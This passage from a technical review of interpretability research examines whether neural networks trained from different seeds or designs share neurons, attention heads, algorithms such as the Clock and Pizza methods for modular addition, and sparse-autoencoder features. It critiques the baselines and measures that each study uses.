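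McCann also fitted a separate rotation at each point in the network. If two models differed only in the coordinates of their residual streams, one rotation would work for every layer, because all the layers share one stream. Theus and colleagues used a single rotation for the whole stream when they aligned two transformers, but they also had to reorder the attention heads and MLP neurons in each layer. Rotation can't replace reordering for neurons, because each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. It is best to remove differences in rotation before comparing features, and then test separately whether the features match.

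### Baselines for a fair comparison

A similarity score of 0.6 means little until researchers know what unrelated networks would score and how well one network agrees with itself.

Shuffling the data gives an estimate of how similar two networks would appear by chance. Gröger and colleagues keep one network's activations in order and shuffle the other's, so that the activations for a picture of a dog might be paired with those for a picture of a car. They recompute the similarity, repeat this many times, and find a threshold that few of the shuffled scores exceed. They count real scores below the threshold as 0 and rescale those above it so that a perfect score is still 1. If the threshold is 0.5, for example, a score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. Researchers who report the best of many layer pairs have to repeat the search on each shuffled dataset, because otherwise the threshold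 won't account for the advantage of picking the highest score.

Shuffling doesn't remove similarity that networks have before training. For instance, two untrained networks of the same design may respond similarly to each other across bright and dark images just because the images differ so much. Researchers should therefore run the same comparison on untrained networks, as Davari and colleagues did. For autoencoders, Li used a version whose decoder vectors stayed at their random starting values, and none of its features passed the ablation test.

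Researchers can estimate the highest score they could reasonably expect by measuring one network twice, as Ladwig and colleagues did with brains. If the two measurements agree at only 0.7, a score of 0.65 between different networks is close to that limit. If the comparison uses sparse autoencoders, the repeat measurement should include training a second autoencoder on the same network from a new seed. Paulo and Belrose found that two such autoencoders can share fewer than half of their latents, so an equally low figure for two different networks would not show that the networks themselves differ.

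## Do models trained from different seeds grow the same neurons and attention heads?

When researchers retrain the same architecture from a new seed, most neurons in the new model have no close counterpart in the original. Attention heads match better, especially in the early layers. Heads that attend to the previous token appear at about the same point in training in every run, but not always in the same layer. These comparisons cover models with at most 410 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

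### How alike the models' outputs are

Different internal parts would be unsurprising in two models that behaved differently. The best data on how models differ between seeds come from Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same collection of English text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which makes ten models of each size with the original runs. The seeds changed the order and grouping of the training text as well as the starting weights, so a difference between two runs could come from either.

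Runs of the same size had similar average accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The exceptions were two of the ten 410M runs, in which training became unstable and performance suddenly dropped. Agreement on individual questions was much weaker. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and c is the share expected by chance. Kappa between runs peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5. If each question has four options and the models choose each option equally often, c is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5% of questions. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect the early peak occurred because all the models started out with the same wrong default answers.

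Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five of the ten runs at each size gave to every possible next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s))

The sum runs over all tokens s, and p and q are the two models' probabilities. The result is 0 if the models agree exactly, and 0.51 if one model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

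The models became more alike during some stages of training and less alike during others. For the first 16 training steps, they all gave nearly equal probabilities to every token. They then converged until about step 256, as they learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they diverged sharply as they began to use context, even though each was getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended up about as different from one another as before training. The models were more alike on common tokens than on rare ones, and more alike on function words such as "the" than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they differed more after training than before it.

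At least at these sizes, two runs with equal accuracy therefore still behave differently. Some of the differences between their neurons and heads may be associated with differences in what they predict.

### Neurons with counterparts in other models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) made an early large comparison of neurons across language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They used five seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, from a public replication of OpenAI's models. They computed the correlation between each neuron in one model and every neuron in the other four models of the same size, over 100 million tokens of text, and kept the best match in each of the four.

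To allow for chance matches, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of those neurons. They defined a neuron's excess correlation as

average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among mixtures)

The mixtures carry roughly the same information as the neurons, so a high excess correlation shows that the other model has a counterpart to the individual neuron, not just similar information somewhere in the layer.

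Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledge that there is no principled cut-off. By this standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) in one GPT-2 medium model were universal. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. One explanation they suggest is that larger models have proportionally fewer universal neurons. But Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 small, and its share is close to GPT-2 medium's, so size alone can't explain the differences.

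If a neuron had a close match in one of the other four models, it usually had one in the rest, typically at a similar depth. Most of these universal neurons also had a recognisable role. The most common type responds to one particular word or part of a word and is found mostly in the first two layers. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a neuron that responds most strongly to the letter on its own and less strongly to tokens that start with it. Other universal neurons respond to a comma in the previous token, a position in the text, a grammatical property such as negation, or a topic such as medicine.

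In later layers, a neuron's effect on the output was more informative. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, while suppression neurons lower it. In all five GPT-2 medium models, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the network, and suppression neurons became more common in the last layers. Because this pattern concerns how many neurons of each type a layer has, it can recur in every seed even if few individual neurons have counterparts in the other models.

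Some neurons had less direct effects. An entropy neuron adds a large vector to the residual stream that hardly favours any token over another. The network rescales the stream before it computes the logits, so this vector makes everything else in the stream smaller and the final probabilities more even. Another type makes an attention head focus on the first token of the text. Heads typically copy very little from that token, so this effectively switches the head off. Gurnee and colleagues tested both roles by changing the neurons' activations, but only in one or two models, so the evidence that these roles recur across seeds is weaker.

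The universal neurons are few, but *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that ablating them significantly worsens a model's predictions. It also reports that most remain universal at later checkpoints.

Models with few matching neurons can still represent the same things. All five models could represent "plural" but spread it over different combinations of neurons. The 1 to 5% is an estimate of how often two models each use a single neuron for the same function, so the share of features they have in common could be much higher.

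### The stability of attention heads

A head's attention pattern is easier to compare across models than most internal quantities. It is a table with a row for each token in the prompt, and each row shows how the head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones. The rows and columns refer to the same tokens in every model, so researchers don't have to align the models' internal coordinates first.

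Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, using 26 transformer configurations with 7 million to 124 million parameters. They trained 24 of these from 50 different seeds each. Those 24 had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP blocks, and used either Adam or AdamW as the training algorithm. They trained the other two five times each. Both had the 12-layer design of GPT-2 small, one using Adam and the other AdamW.

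To score a head in one run, the team followed four steps:

1. On one prompt, compute the cosine similarity between the head's attention pattern and that of a head in the same layer of another run, treating each table as one long vector.
2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Do the same for every head in that layer of the other run, and keep the highest average.
4. Average these best scores over all the other runs.

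In symbols, the stability of head i is

S(i) = (1/(N − 1)) Σ maxⱼ s(i, j)

where N is the number of runs, the sum is over the other runs, and s(i, j) is the average from step 2 for head j. For example, if a head's best partner scores 0.9 in a second run and 0.7 in a third, its stability across the three runs is 0.8.

In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, MLP blocks and Adam, the average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Other deep configurations had a similar dip. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was 40 to 80% of the way through, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider than in shallower models. Allowing matches between heads in different layers raised the scores only slightly. The best match for most heads was at the same depth, though heads in the middle layers matched neighbouring layers more often.

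Even unrelated heads would score above 0 on this measure, because attention can't be negative and some entries of the tables agree automatically. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first token. The first token can attend only to itself, and the second token attends to the first in both heads, so the first two rows of their tables are identical. On a prompt of n tokens, the heads therefore have a cosine similarity of 2/n, which is 0.4 for five tokens and 0.04 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but part of the fall could come from the shrinking share of entries that agree automatically.

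The high scores in early layers also call for some caution. Bali and colleagues found that heads within an early or late layer have similar patterns, while those in the middle layers are more distinctive. If all eight heads in a layer look much alike, each will closely match some head in another run, whether or not the two have the same specific role. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline for this when they compared neurons, but the score for heads doesn't. The lower scores in the middle layers are still informative, because a distinctive head would score highly if other runs had the same head.

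### Weight decay makes heads more stable

Bali and colleagues looked for properties of a layer that correlate with instability. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, although the correlation between weight size and stability ranged from −0.03 to −0.96.

AdamW differs from Adam in how it applies weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. The team therefore expected AdamW to make attention heads more stable, and it did. Stability improved clearly in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP blocks and in all the models without them, but only slightly in the shallower models with MLP blocks. Replacing Adam with AdamW barely changed how well the models predicted text.

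This suggests that some of the variation between seeds is avoidable. The similarity between heads could also be partly an effect of how it is measured. Smaller query weights tend to spread a head's attention more evenly, and two evenly spread patterns look alike even if the heads do different things with the information they collect. Testing whether ablating the matched heads has similar effects would help distinguish these explanations.

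### The residual stream and the importance of unstable heads

Bali and colleagues scored the residual stream as more similar across runs than the heads that write to it, and suggest that this could explain how models with different attention patterns produce similar outputs. However, they used a different measure for each. They scored heads by the cosine similarity of their attention patterns and the stream by CKA, which can be high even for unrelated layers. With one activation from each of 100 prompts, two unrelated 512-dimensional streams would have a linear CKA of about 0.84. Bali and colleagues used a non-linear version, so that figure is only a rough guide, but without a baseline for each measure, the stream's higher score is weak evidence that it is more similar across runs than the heads are.

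Bali and colleagues also tested whether the unstable heads matter. In one run of each configuration, they ablated each head by setting its output to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within each layer, they then correlated this drop in performance with the heads' stability. The correlations became more negative in later layers, so the less stable heads there tended to be more important. If this holds up, researchers who study important heads in late layers would be studying the ones least likely to recur in another run. But each correlation uses only 8 to 16 heads, and Bali and colleagues describe them as small and somewhat noisy.

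Parts that differ between seeds can also be parts the model doesn't use. In the small bracket-tracking transformer that McCann studied, ablating either of two heads had almost no effect, though their weights were about as large as those of the heads the model used. These weights differed from seed to seed because training didn't constrain them to match. They accounted for much of the difference in weights between models but almost none of the difference in behaviour. Researchers who count mismatched heads without ablating them could therefore overstate how differently two models work.

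In its summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* asks whether two labs that trained the same architecture would find the same circuits. Its experiments answer a narrower question because they compare attention patterns, which don't establish what a head does. Two heads with the same pattern could belong to different circuits, and two circuits could do the same job with somewhat different patterns.

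### When heads appear and where

Researchers can also look for one kind of head in every run instead of matching all the heads. Trott did this for heads that attend to the previous token, using nine of the PolyPythias seeds at each of four sizes: 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. Trott ran sentences from ten English stories through each model at 16 checkpoints. A head's score was the average attention that each token paid to the one before it:

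R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the previous token, and the sum starts at the second token. A score of 1 means the head attends only to the previous token.

Trott tracked each model's highest head score through training. In all four sizes, this score rose steeply at around step 1,000, after the model had processed about 2 billion tokens. The average correlation was 0.99 between curves from two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between curves from models of different sizes. In larger models, the score started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

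These correlations are weaker evidence of consistency than their size suggests. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints are from step 1,000 or earlier, when most of the scores were still low. Any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and stay high will be strongly correlated, even if they differ in detail. The shared timing of the rise is better evidence, and it holds across 36 models, including the two 410M runs with unstable training.

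The position of previous-token heads was less consistent. In the 14M models, which have six layers, the strongest ones were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across the four model sizes, these heads tended somewhat toward the middle layers, but the layer varied considerably.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same split between layers in a study of ambiguous words. For example, "lamb" means an animal in "friendly lamb" and meat in "marinated lamb". Rivière and Trott measured how differently a model represents the noun in two such sentences, and how well this difference predicts people's ratings of how related the two meanings are. They also looked for heads that attend strongly from the noun to the adjective.

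In all nine Pythia-14M seeds, performance changed sharply at similar checkpoints, though final performance varied somewhat. Attention to the adjective changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. This difference can't be attributed to the starting weights alone, because the PolyPythias seeds also changed how the training text was ordered and grouped. Rivière and Trott, however, describe the nine models as having the same sequence of training text.

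This does not independently confirm Trott's result, because both studies used the same nine 14M models. The adjective also always came directly before the noun, so a head that attends to the previous token would score highly in both. In the original Pythia-14M release, two heads in layer 3 looked similar on these sentences because both attended to the adjective. When Rivière and Trott changed the wording to "friendly sort of lamb", one still attended to "friendly", but the other switched to the word just before "lamb".

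Rivière and Trott also disabled these two heads by zeroing the weights that direct their attention. This hurt the model's ability to distinguish meanings more than disabling two other heads in the same layer did. They tested only the original release, so we don't know whether the layer 4 heads in other seeds, which have a similar attention pattern, also have a similar effect.

### Abilities that only some seeds learn

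Simple heads may appear at a predictable point in training even when the abilities that depend on them do not. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Pythia seeds at each of the five sizes. In one task, the model was given the numbers from 1 to 9, then the same sequence again up to 8, and had to predict 9. The task counted as solved at the first checkpoint where 9 was the model's most likely next token.

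At the smaller sizes, models from some seeds never solved the task. At 160M and 410M, models from all ten seeds solved it, but at different points in training. Larger models solved it earlier on average. Three other tasks, including indirect object identification, gave similar results.

The ability appeared when several heads acquired the right attention patterns together. In one run, a head that attends to the previous token and another that finds the number to copy both went from nearly uniform attention to clear patterns between consecutive checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues then inserted the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that solved a task into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, which is good evidence that learning where to attend had been the obstacle. The patterns came from the same run, so the experiment doesn't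 test whether heads from one seed would work in a model trained from another.

Baherwani and colleagues' results don't contradict Trott's. A model can have a strong previous-token head by step 1,000 and still lack the other heads that a task requires. Their test is also stricter, because the model's top answer to a single prompt must be correct. A model fails if it gives the correct answer, 9, a probability just below that of another number, so small differences between seeds can greatly change when a model succeeds. They chose single prompts because the timing varied slightly from one prompt to another.

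They also trained small transformers on an artificial task with a known correct attention pattern. The model read 16 random binary digits and had to produce 16 more, each of which depended on three of the originals. The loss fell in sudden steps as heads learned which three digits to attend to for each output. Models trained from different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times, even though the task had only one correct attention pattern.

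## Can networks run the same algorithm on different parts?

Two networks can run the same algorithm even if few of their neurons or attention heads match. The clearest evidence comes from small networks that do arithmetic, because researchers can often work out the whole calculation. Networks trained on the same arithmetic task tend to use variants of one method, and the variant can change with the random seed or the network's design. Researchers disagree about whether these variants count as one algorithm or several. In language models, the evidence for shared algorithms is less direct.

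### Modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. A clock uses a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds with a modulus of 113, as Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explain in *A Toy Model of Universality*. The network places every number on a circle. For a modulus n and a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a is at the angle 2πka/n, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. It then adds the angles of the two inputs using trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Finally, it scores every possible answer c:

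score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

With n = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the scores for two frequencies are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.28 | 2 | −0.28 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −1.12 | 0.40 |

Both frequencies give the highest score to the right answer, 1, so one seed could produce a network that uses k = 1 and another could produce one that uses k = 3. Their neurons would look unrelated, because the waves cos(2πa/7) and cos(6πa/7) have a correlation of exactly 0 over the numbers 0 to 6. A search for matching neurons could therefore miss that the two networks follow the same steps.

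Trained networks usually combine several frequencies, which widens the margin between the right answer and the best wrong one. In the table, that margin is 0.38 with one frequency and 1.60 with two.

### Strong and weak universality

Modular addition is an example of a mathematical group, a collection of reversible operations with a rule for combining them. Another group consists of the 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use one general method for all such tasks.

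The method relies on assigning a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. Mathematicians call this a representation of the group, which has nothing to do with a network's internal representations. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a different group representation. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

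1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab), the matrix of the combined element.
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. It is highest when c is the right answer.

For rotations, the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), so the Fourier method for modular addition is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues trained two kinds of network on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all the networks used this algorithm. They then trained networks on the five-card shuffles from 50 seeds. Most of these networks used two group representations and some used more, but which ones they used varied. The most common were a one-dimensional representation, which records whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, and a four-dimensional one called the standard representation. No network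 used the six-dimensional one.

Many networks learned five-dimensional representations when four dimensions would have been enough, although the team had expected simpler representations to be more common. The networks also learned the standard representation more often than another with the same number of dimensions that would have performed better for the same total size of weights.

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality means that all models trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality means that the models share underlying principles but implement them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They considered their results compelling evidence for the weak version and against the strong one. The networks all drew on a common set of features and circuits, like the periodic table that Olah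 and colleagues hoped for, but different networks used different members of that set.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks can also differ in how they combine the two inputs. They trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Ordinary transformers used the method above, called the Clock. Transformers with attention fixed to weight both inputs equally used a different method, called the Pizza.

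Both methods start by placing the numbers on a circle. The Clock adds the angles, whereas the Pizza takes the point halfway between the two inputs. For all pairs with the same sum, this midpoint lies on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. The resulting score is

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/n)| cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

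The first factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. With a modulus of 7 and k = 1, the pairs (4, 4), (3, 5) and (2, 6) all have the answer 1. The Clock scores that answer 1 for all three pairs, but the Pizza scores it 1, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively. When two inputs are nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet and are hard to tell apart.

Pizza networks compensate by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a fixed-attention Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for an ordinary transformer. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores on each isolated circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

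A network's design largely determined which method it learned. The Clock has to multiply coordinates, which attention can do, while the Pizza only needs absolute values, which a ReLU layer can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues trained a range of networks that mixed fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the learned method switched from the Pizza to the Clock, and in wider networks the switch happened at a larger share. These results show that similar designs can lead to different methods, but they are weaker evidence on whether two seeds of one design would differ.

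The two methods may also cover only a minority of the networks. 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later work. But their criterion for a circle was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have used imperfect circles.

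### A dispute about card shuffles

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the card-shuffling experiment with the same network design and reached a different conclusion. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, they report that the neurons track where particular cards go and that the networks don't multiply matrices.

Suppose a neuron checks whether the card in position 1 ends up in position 5 after two shuffles. It assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to positions 1 through 5. If the first shuffle moves the card to position 2, the neuron starts with 2. It then subtracts the value of the position that the second shuffle sends to position 5. If that is position 2, the total is 2 − 2 = 0, and the card ends up in position 5. If it is position 4, the total is 2 − (−2) = 4, and the card ends up somewhere else. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and final positions,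 identify the combined shuffle.

All the shuffles that send position 1 to position 2 form a coset, which is one of the equal-sized classes that a subgroup divides a group into. A neuron of this kind gives the same value to every shuffle in a coset. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on shuffles of five cards and 100 on shuffles of six. More than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most of those hardly varied within a coset.

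They also tested a prediction specific to cosets. ReLU replaces negative totals with 0, which makes some mismatches look like matches, so networks need extra neurons to correct for this. If the explanation is right, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because only true matches would then give 0. When they made this change in the trained five-card networks, accuracy stayed at 100% and the average error fell, which there would be no reason to expect if the networks used the matrix algorithm.

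Stander and colleagues consider most of the original evidence consistent with both explanations. For example, they prove that counting shared cosets produces scores that correlate with the traces in the matrix algorithm. But they find no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the one-dimensional representation, where the matrices are single numbers. Chughtai and colleagues had reported that they could recover the matrices of the combined shuffle almost exactly from the network's neurons. The two teams therefore disagree about what the networks compute as well as how to describe it.

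The two explanations are mathematically connected. The 25 facts about where each card goes form a five-by-five table of zeros and ones, and this table is a representation of the group. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) gives the general rule that any representation breaks down uniquely into basic ones. For five cards, the table breaks down into a constant part and the standard representation. A network that only tracks cards therefore also contains the standard matrices in another form, so finding them in its neurons doesn't show that it multiplied matrices to compute its answer. The test with absolute values is stronger evidence because it changes the network in a way that distinguishes the two explanations.

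### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset method are versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem says that a number's remainders after division by several smaller numbers can be enough to identify it. For example, a remainder of 3 after division by 7 narrows the numbers from 0 to 90 down to one coset, a remainder of 10 after division by 13 narrows them down to another, and only 10 is in both.

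A prime modulus such as 7 has no smaller factors to divide by, but the frequencies can narrow down the answer in a similar way. In the table above, the scores for k = 1 are positive for the answers 0, 1 and 2, and the scores for k = 3 are positive for 1, 3 and 6. Only the right answer, 1, is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets. The numbers 3, 1 and 6 are neighbours if one counts around the circle in steps of 5, which gives the order 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2. With the numbers in this order, the wave for k = 3 has the same shape as the wave for k = 1.

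The team tested this account on networks with one to four layers, including the designs that learn the Clock and the Pizza. They fitted waves to the neurons' values, and in most settings, replacing the real values with the fitted ones didn't reduce accuracy. Simple waves fitted first-layer neurons well in every design, but later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that gave exact cosets.

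The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If a network picks m frequencies at random, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, as long as

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59, and eight for a modulus of 5,900. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, except in networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding of the inputs, which used every available frequency. These networks can't differ from one another in which frequencies they use, so how much networks trained from different seeds differ depends partly on their design.

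McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their definition implies almost directly that a neuron whose response is a wave responds to approximate cosets. Their main evidence is therefore that neurons in so many networks respond in waves. This is compatible with the low share of circular networks that Zhong and colleagues found, because that team examined how networks arrange the input numbers, while McCracken and colleagues examined the neurons that process them.

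The teams studying modular addition mostly agree about the facts but differ over what counts as an algorithm. Zhong and colleagues compare the calculations that networks perform on each circle, while McCracken and colleagues compare the strategy of the network as a whole. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also emphasises what the networks share, arguing that they all arrange their output scores in a similar ring and that the arrangement in Pizza networks is a flattened version of a more general one. The broad description could help explain why a network can add at all, but predicting which pairs of numbers it is most likely to get wrong requires knowing whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza.

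The claim that the same algorithm extends to card shuffles is more speculative. McCracken and colleagues did not train networks on shuffles. They rely on the results of Stander and colleagues and on the fact that exact cosets are a special case of approximate ones. They conjecture that the algorithm extends to all groups, but have not tested groups with a structure between these two extremes.

### Algorithmic cores

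Researchers can't yet write down the complete algorithm of a large language model, so they need another way to check whether two models compute the same way. Schiffman (2026) proposes one in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*. A core is a small set of directions in a layer's activations that is necessary and sufficient for the model to do a task.

To find it, Schiffman looks for directions along which the activations vary a lot and small changes have a large effect on the output. Let H be a table of the activations, with one row for each input and the average subtracted. Let J be a table of how quickly each output changes with each activation. The method computes the singular value decomposition

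HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ

which ranks directions by the combination of both properties. In the simplest case, where the directions don't interact, each direction's score is its variation times its effect. A direction with a variation of 10 and no effect scores 0, one with 2 and 3 scores 6, and one with 0.1 and 5 scores 0.5. Schiffman keeps the top few directions as the core, then tests them by removing everything else from the layer and, separately, by removing only the core.

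In the first test, three one-layer transformers with different seeds learned to predict a four-state sequence. At each step, the sequence stays in the same state with 75% probability or moves to the next. Each network had a core of three directions out of 64. Accuracy stayed at 74.8%, close to the best possible, with only the core, and fell to about 25%, which is chance, without it.

The cores pointed in almost completely different directions, with an overlap of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is unsurprising, since two random sets of three directions in 64 dimensions overlap by about 0.05 on average. Schiffman compared the cores' content using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds the pair of weighted sums, one of each core's coordinates, that correlate most strongly, then repeats the search for sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. For the first pair of networks,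 the three correlations were 0.999, 0.999 and 0.927.

Schiffman also fitted a linear rule that predicts a core's next state from its current one. The rule's eigenvalues, which describe how the state changes over time, closely matched those of the process that generated the sequence. However, any three coordinates that clearly record the current state would give the same eigenvalues, because the states follow that process. The match shows that the method isolated the relevant information, which random directions didn't capture, but not how the network makes its prediction.

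In networks trained on modular addition, the cores contained rotations, as the Fourier method requires, but the frequencies differed between seeds. The number of frequencies also grew when training continued with weight decay, which shrinks the weights. According to Schiffman, this happens because spreading a calculation over many frequencies keeps the weights small. For example, one frequency with a strength of 1 has a squared size of 1, while two with a strength of 0.5 each have a total squared size of 0.5. By the end of training, the networks used nearly all of the 26 available frequencies. Long training could therefore make networks that began with different frequencies more alike.

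### Cores in six language models

Schiffman then compared six language models from four families: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. In each model, the core for choosing between singular and plural verbs was only one direction. Positions along this direction correlated between models, at 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 between families. Two models that distinguish singular from plural will correlate for that reason alone, but the correlations remained positive after Schiffman removed the effect of the nouns' number.

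Indirect object identification gave a more complicated result. Schiffman extracted cores of 7 to 21 directions at the last word of the prompt. These directions were enough for the models to find the right name, and reversing them made the models choose the wrong one. But removing them had little effect in most of the models, so these cores fail the half of the definition that requires them to be necessary.

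The main comparison nevertheless uses these cores. Schiffman first removed everything the task variables and sentence template could explain, then computed canonical correlations for all 15 pairs of models. The three largest correlations averaged 0.65, 0.58 and 0.52, compared with 0.29, 0.25 and 0.23 for shuffled prompts. The models therefore share more than would be expected by chance.

The extraction method could still account for some of the agreement, because it selects directions that affect the same outputs on the same inputs. The experiment with four states shows how large such effects can be. Random sets of three directions from different networks had first and second correlations of 0.89 and 0.65, and cores from untrained networks had 0.90 and 0.79. Only the third correlation clearly separated trained networks from both. It was 0.95 for trained networks, 0.45 for untrained networks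 and 0.16 for random directions.

Shuffling the prompts doesn't control for such effects, so a stricter test for the language models would use random directions from the same layers. The remaining agreement may also have little to do with the algorithm, since Schiffman had already removed the information about the answer. For example, it could partly reflect how the models represent particular names or objects.

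A second experiment provides better evidence. Schiffman extracted cores at two places in the prompt, the repeated name and the last word. Removing both brought performance close to guessing on the prompts used to choose the cores' size, but was less effective on new prompts in some models. Schiffman then fitted a linear rule for each model that predicts the core at the last word from the core at the repeated name. When Schiffman replaced the core at the repeated name with the one from a prompt with the other answer, a model's own rule explained 77% of the resulting change at the last word. Rules from other models explained 60% on average, and about 0% if the alignment between the models was shuffled.

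The rule predicts the effect of an intervention, so its success is harder to attribute to shared sentences alone. This success suggests that the models pass similar information from the repeated name to the end of the prompt. They could still use different heads to do so, and the rule doesn't describe the steps in between.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its state back into the next step. Researchers can follow this state over time to see how the network solves a task. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained thousands of these networks, with different designs, on a few standard tasks. According to Turner and colleagues, the geometry of the networks' activity varied considerably between designs, but the underlying computation was largely the same.

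Turner and colleagues found more variety, both in the timing networks described earlier and in other networks. Their simplest example is a network with two neurons and four weights that starts in the state (1, 0) and has to be in the state (0, 1) at time 10. They trained it from 10,000 random starting points and found several kinds of solution. Some networks move to the target and stay near it, some circle past it repeatedly, and some pass through it once before their activity dies away. All of them are in the right place at time 10, so the training task can't distinguish them.

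Larger networks differed in similar ways. In one task, a network had to remember the strength of a first signal and compare it with that of a second. Some networks stored the strength as a nearly constant state and others as an oscillation. The oscillation had no visible effect on the output for signals like those in training, but it appeared in the output when the signals were stronger and further apart.

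The variety was limited, however. Turner and colleagues reduced each network to a diagram of its main states and the inputs that move it between them. For each task, the 400 networks produced only a few different diagrams. In the timing task, four diagrams covered most of the networks. Turner and colleagues think they found more variety than the earlier study because they used different tasks and tested the networks on inputs unlike those in training. They could also partly predict a network's diagram from its activity on ordinary training inputs.

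## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features each time?

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model from different random seeds share some features. The shared proportion ranges from under 2% to over 90%, depending on the SAEs' size, how they are trained and what counts as a match. The shared features account for most of the reconstruction of the model's activations. Researchers know much less about whether separately trained models have the same features.

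### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation h from one layer of a model and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z = σ(Eh + b)

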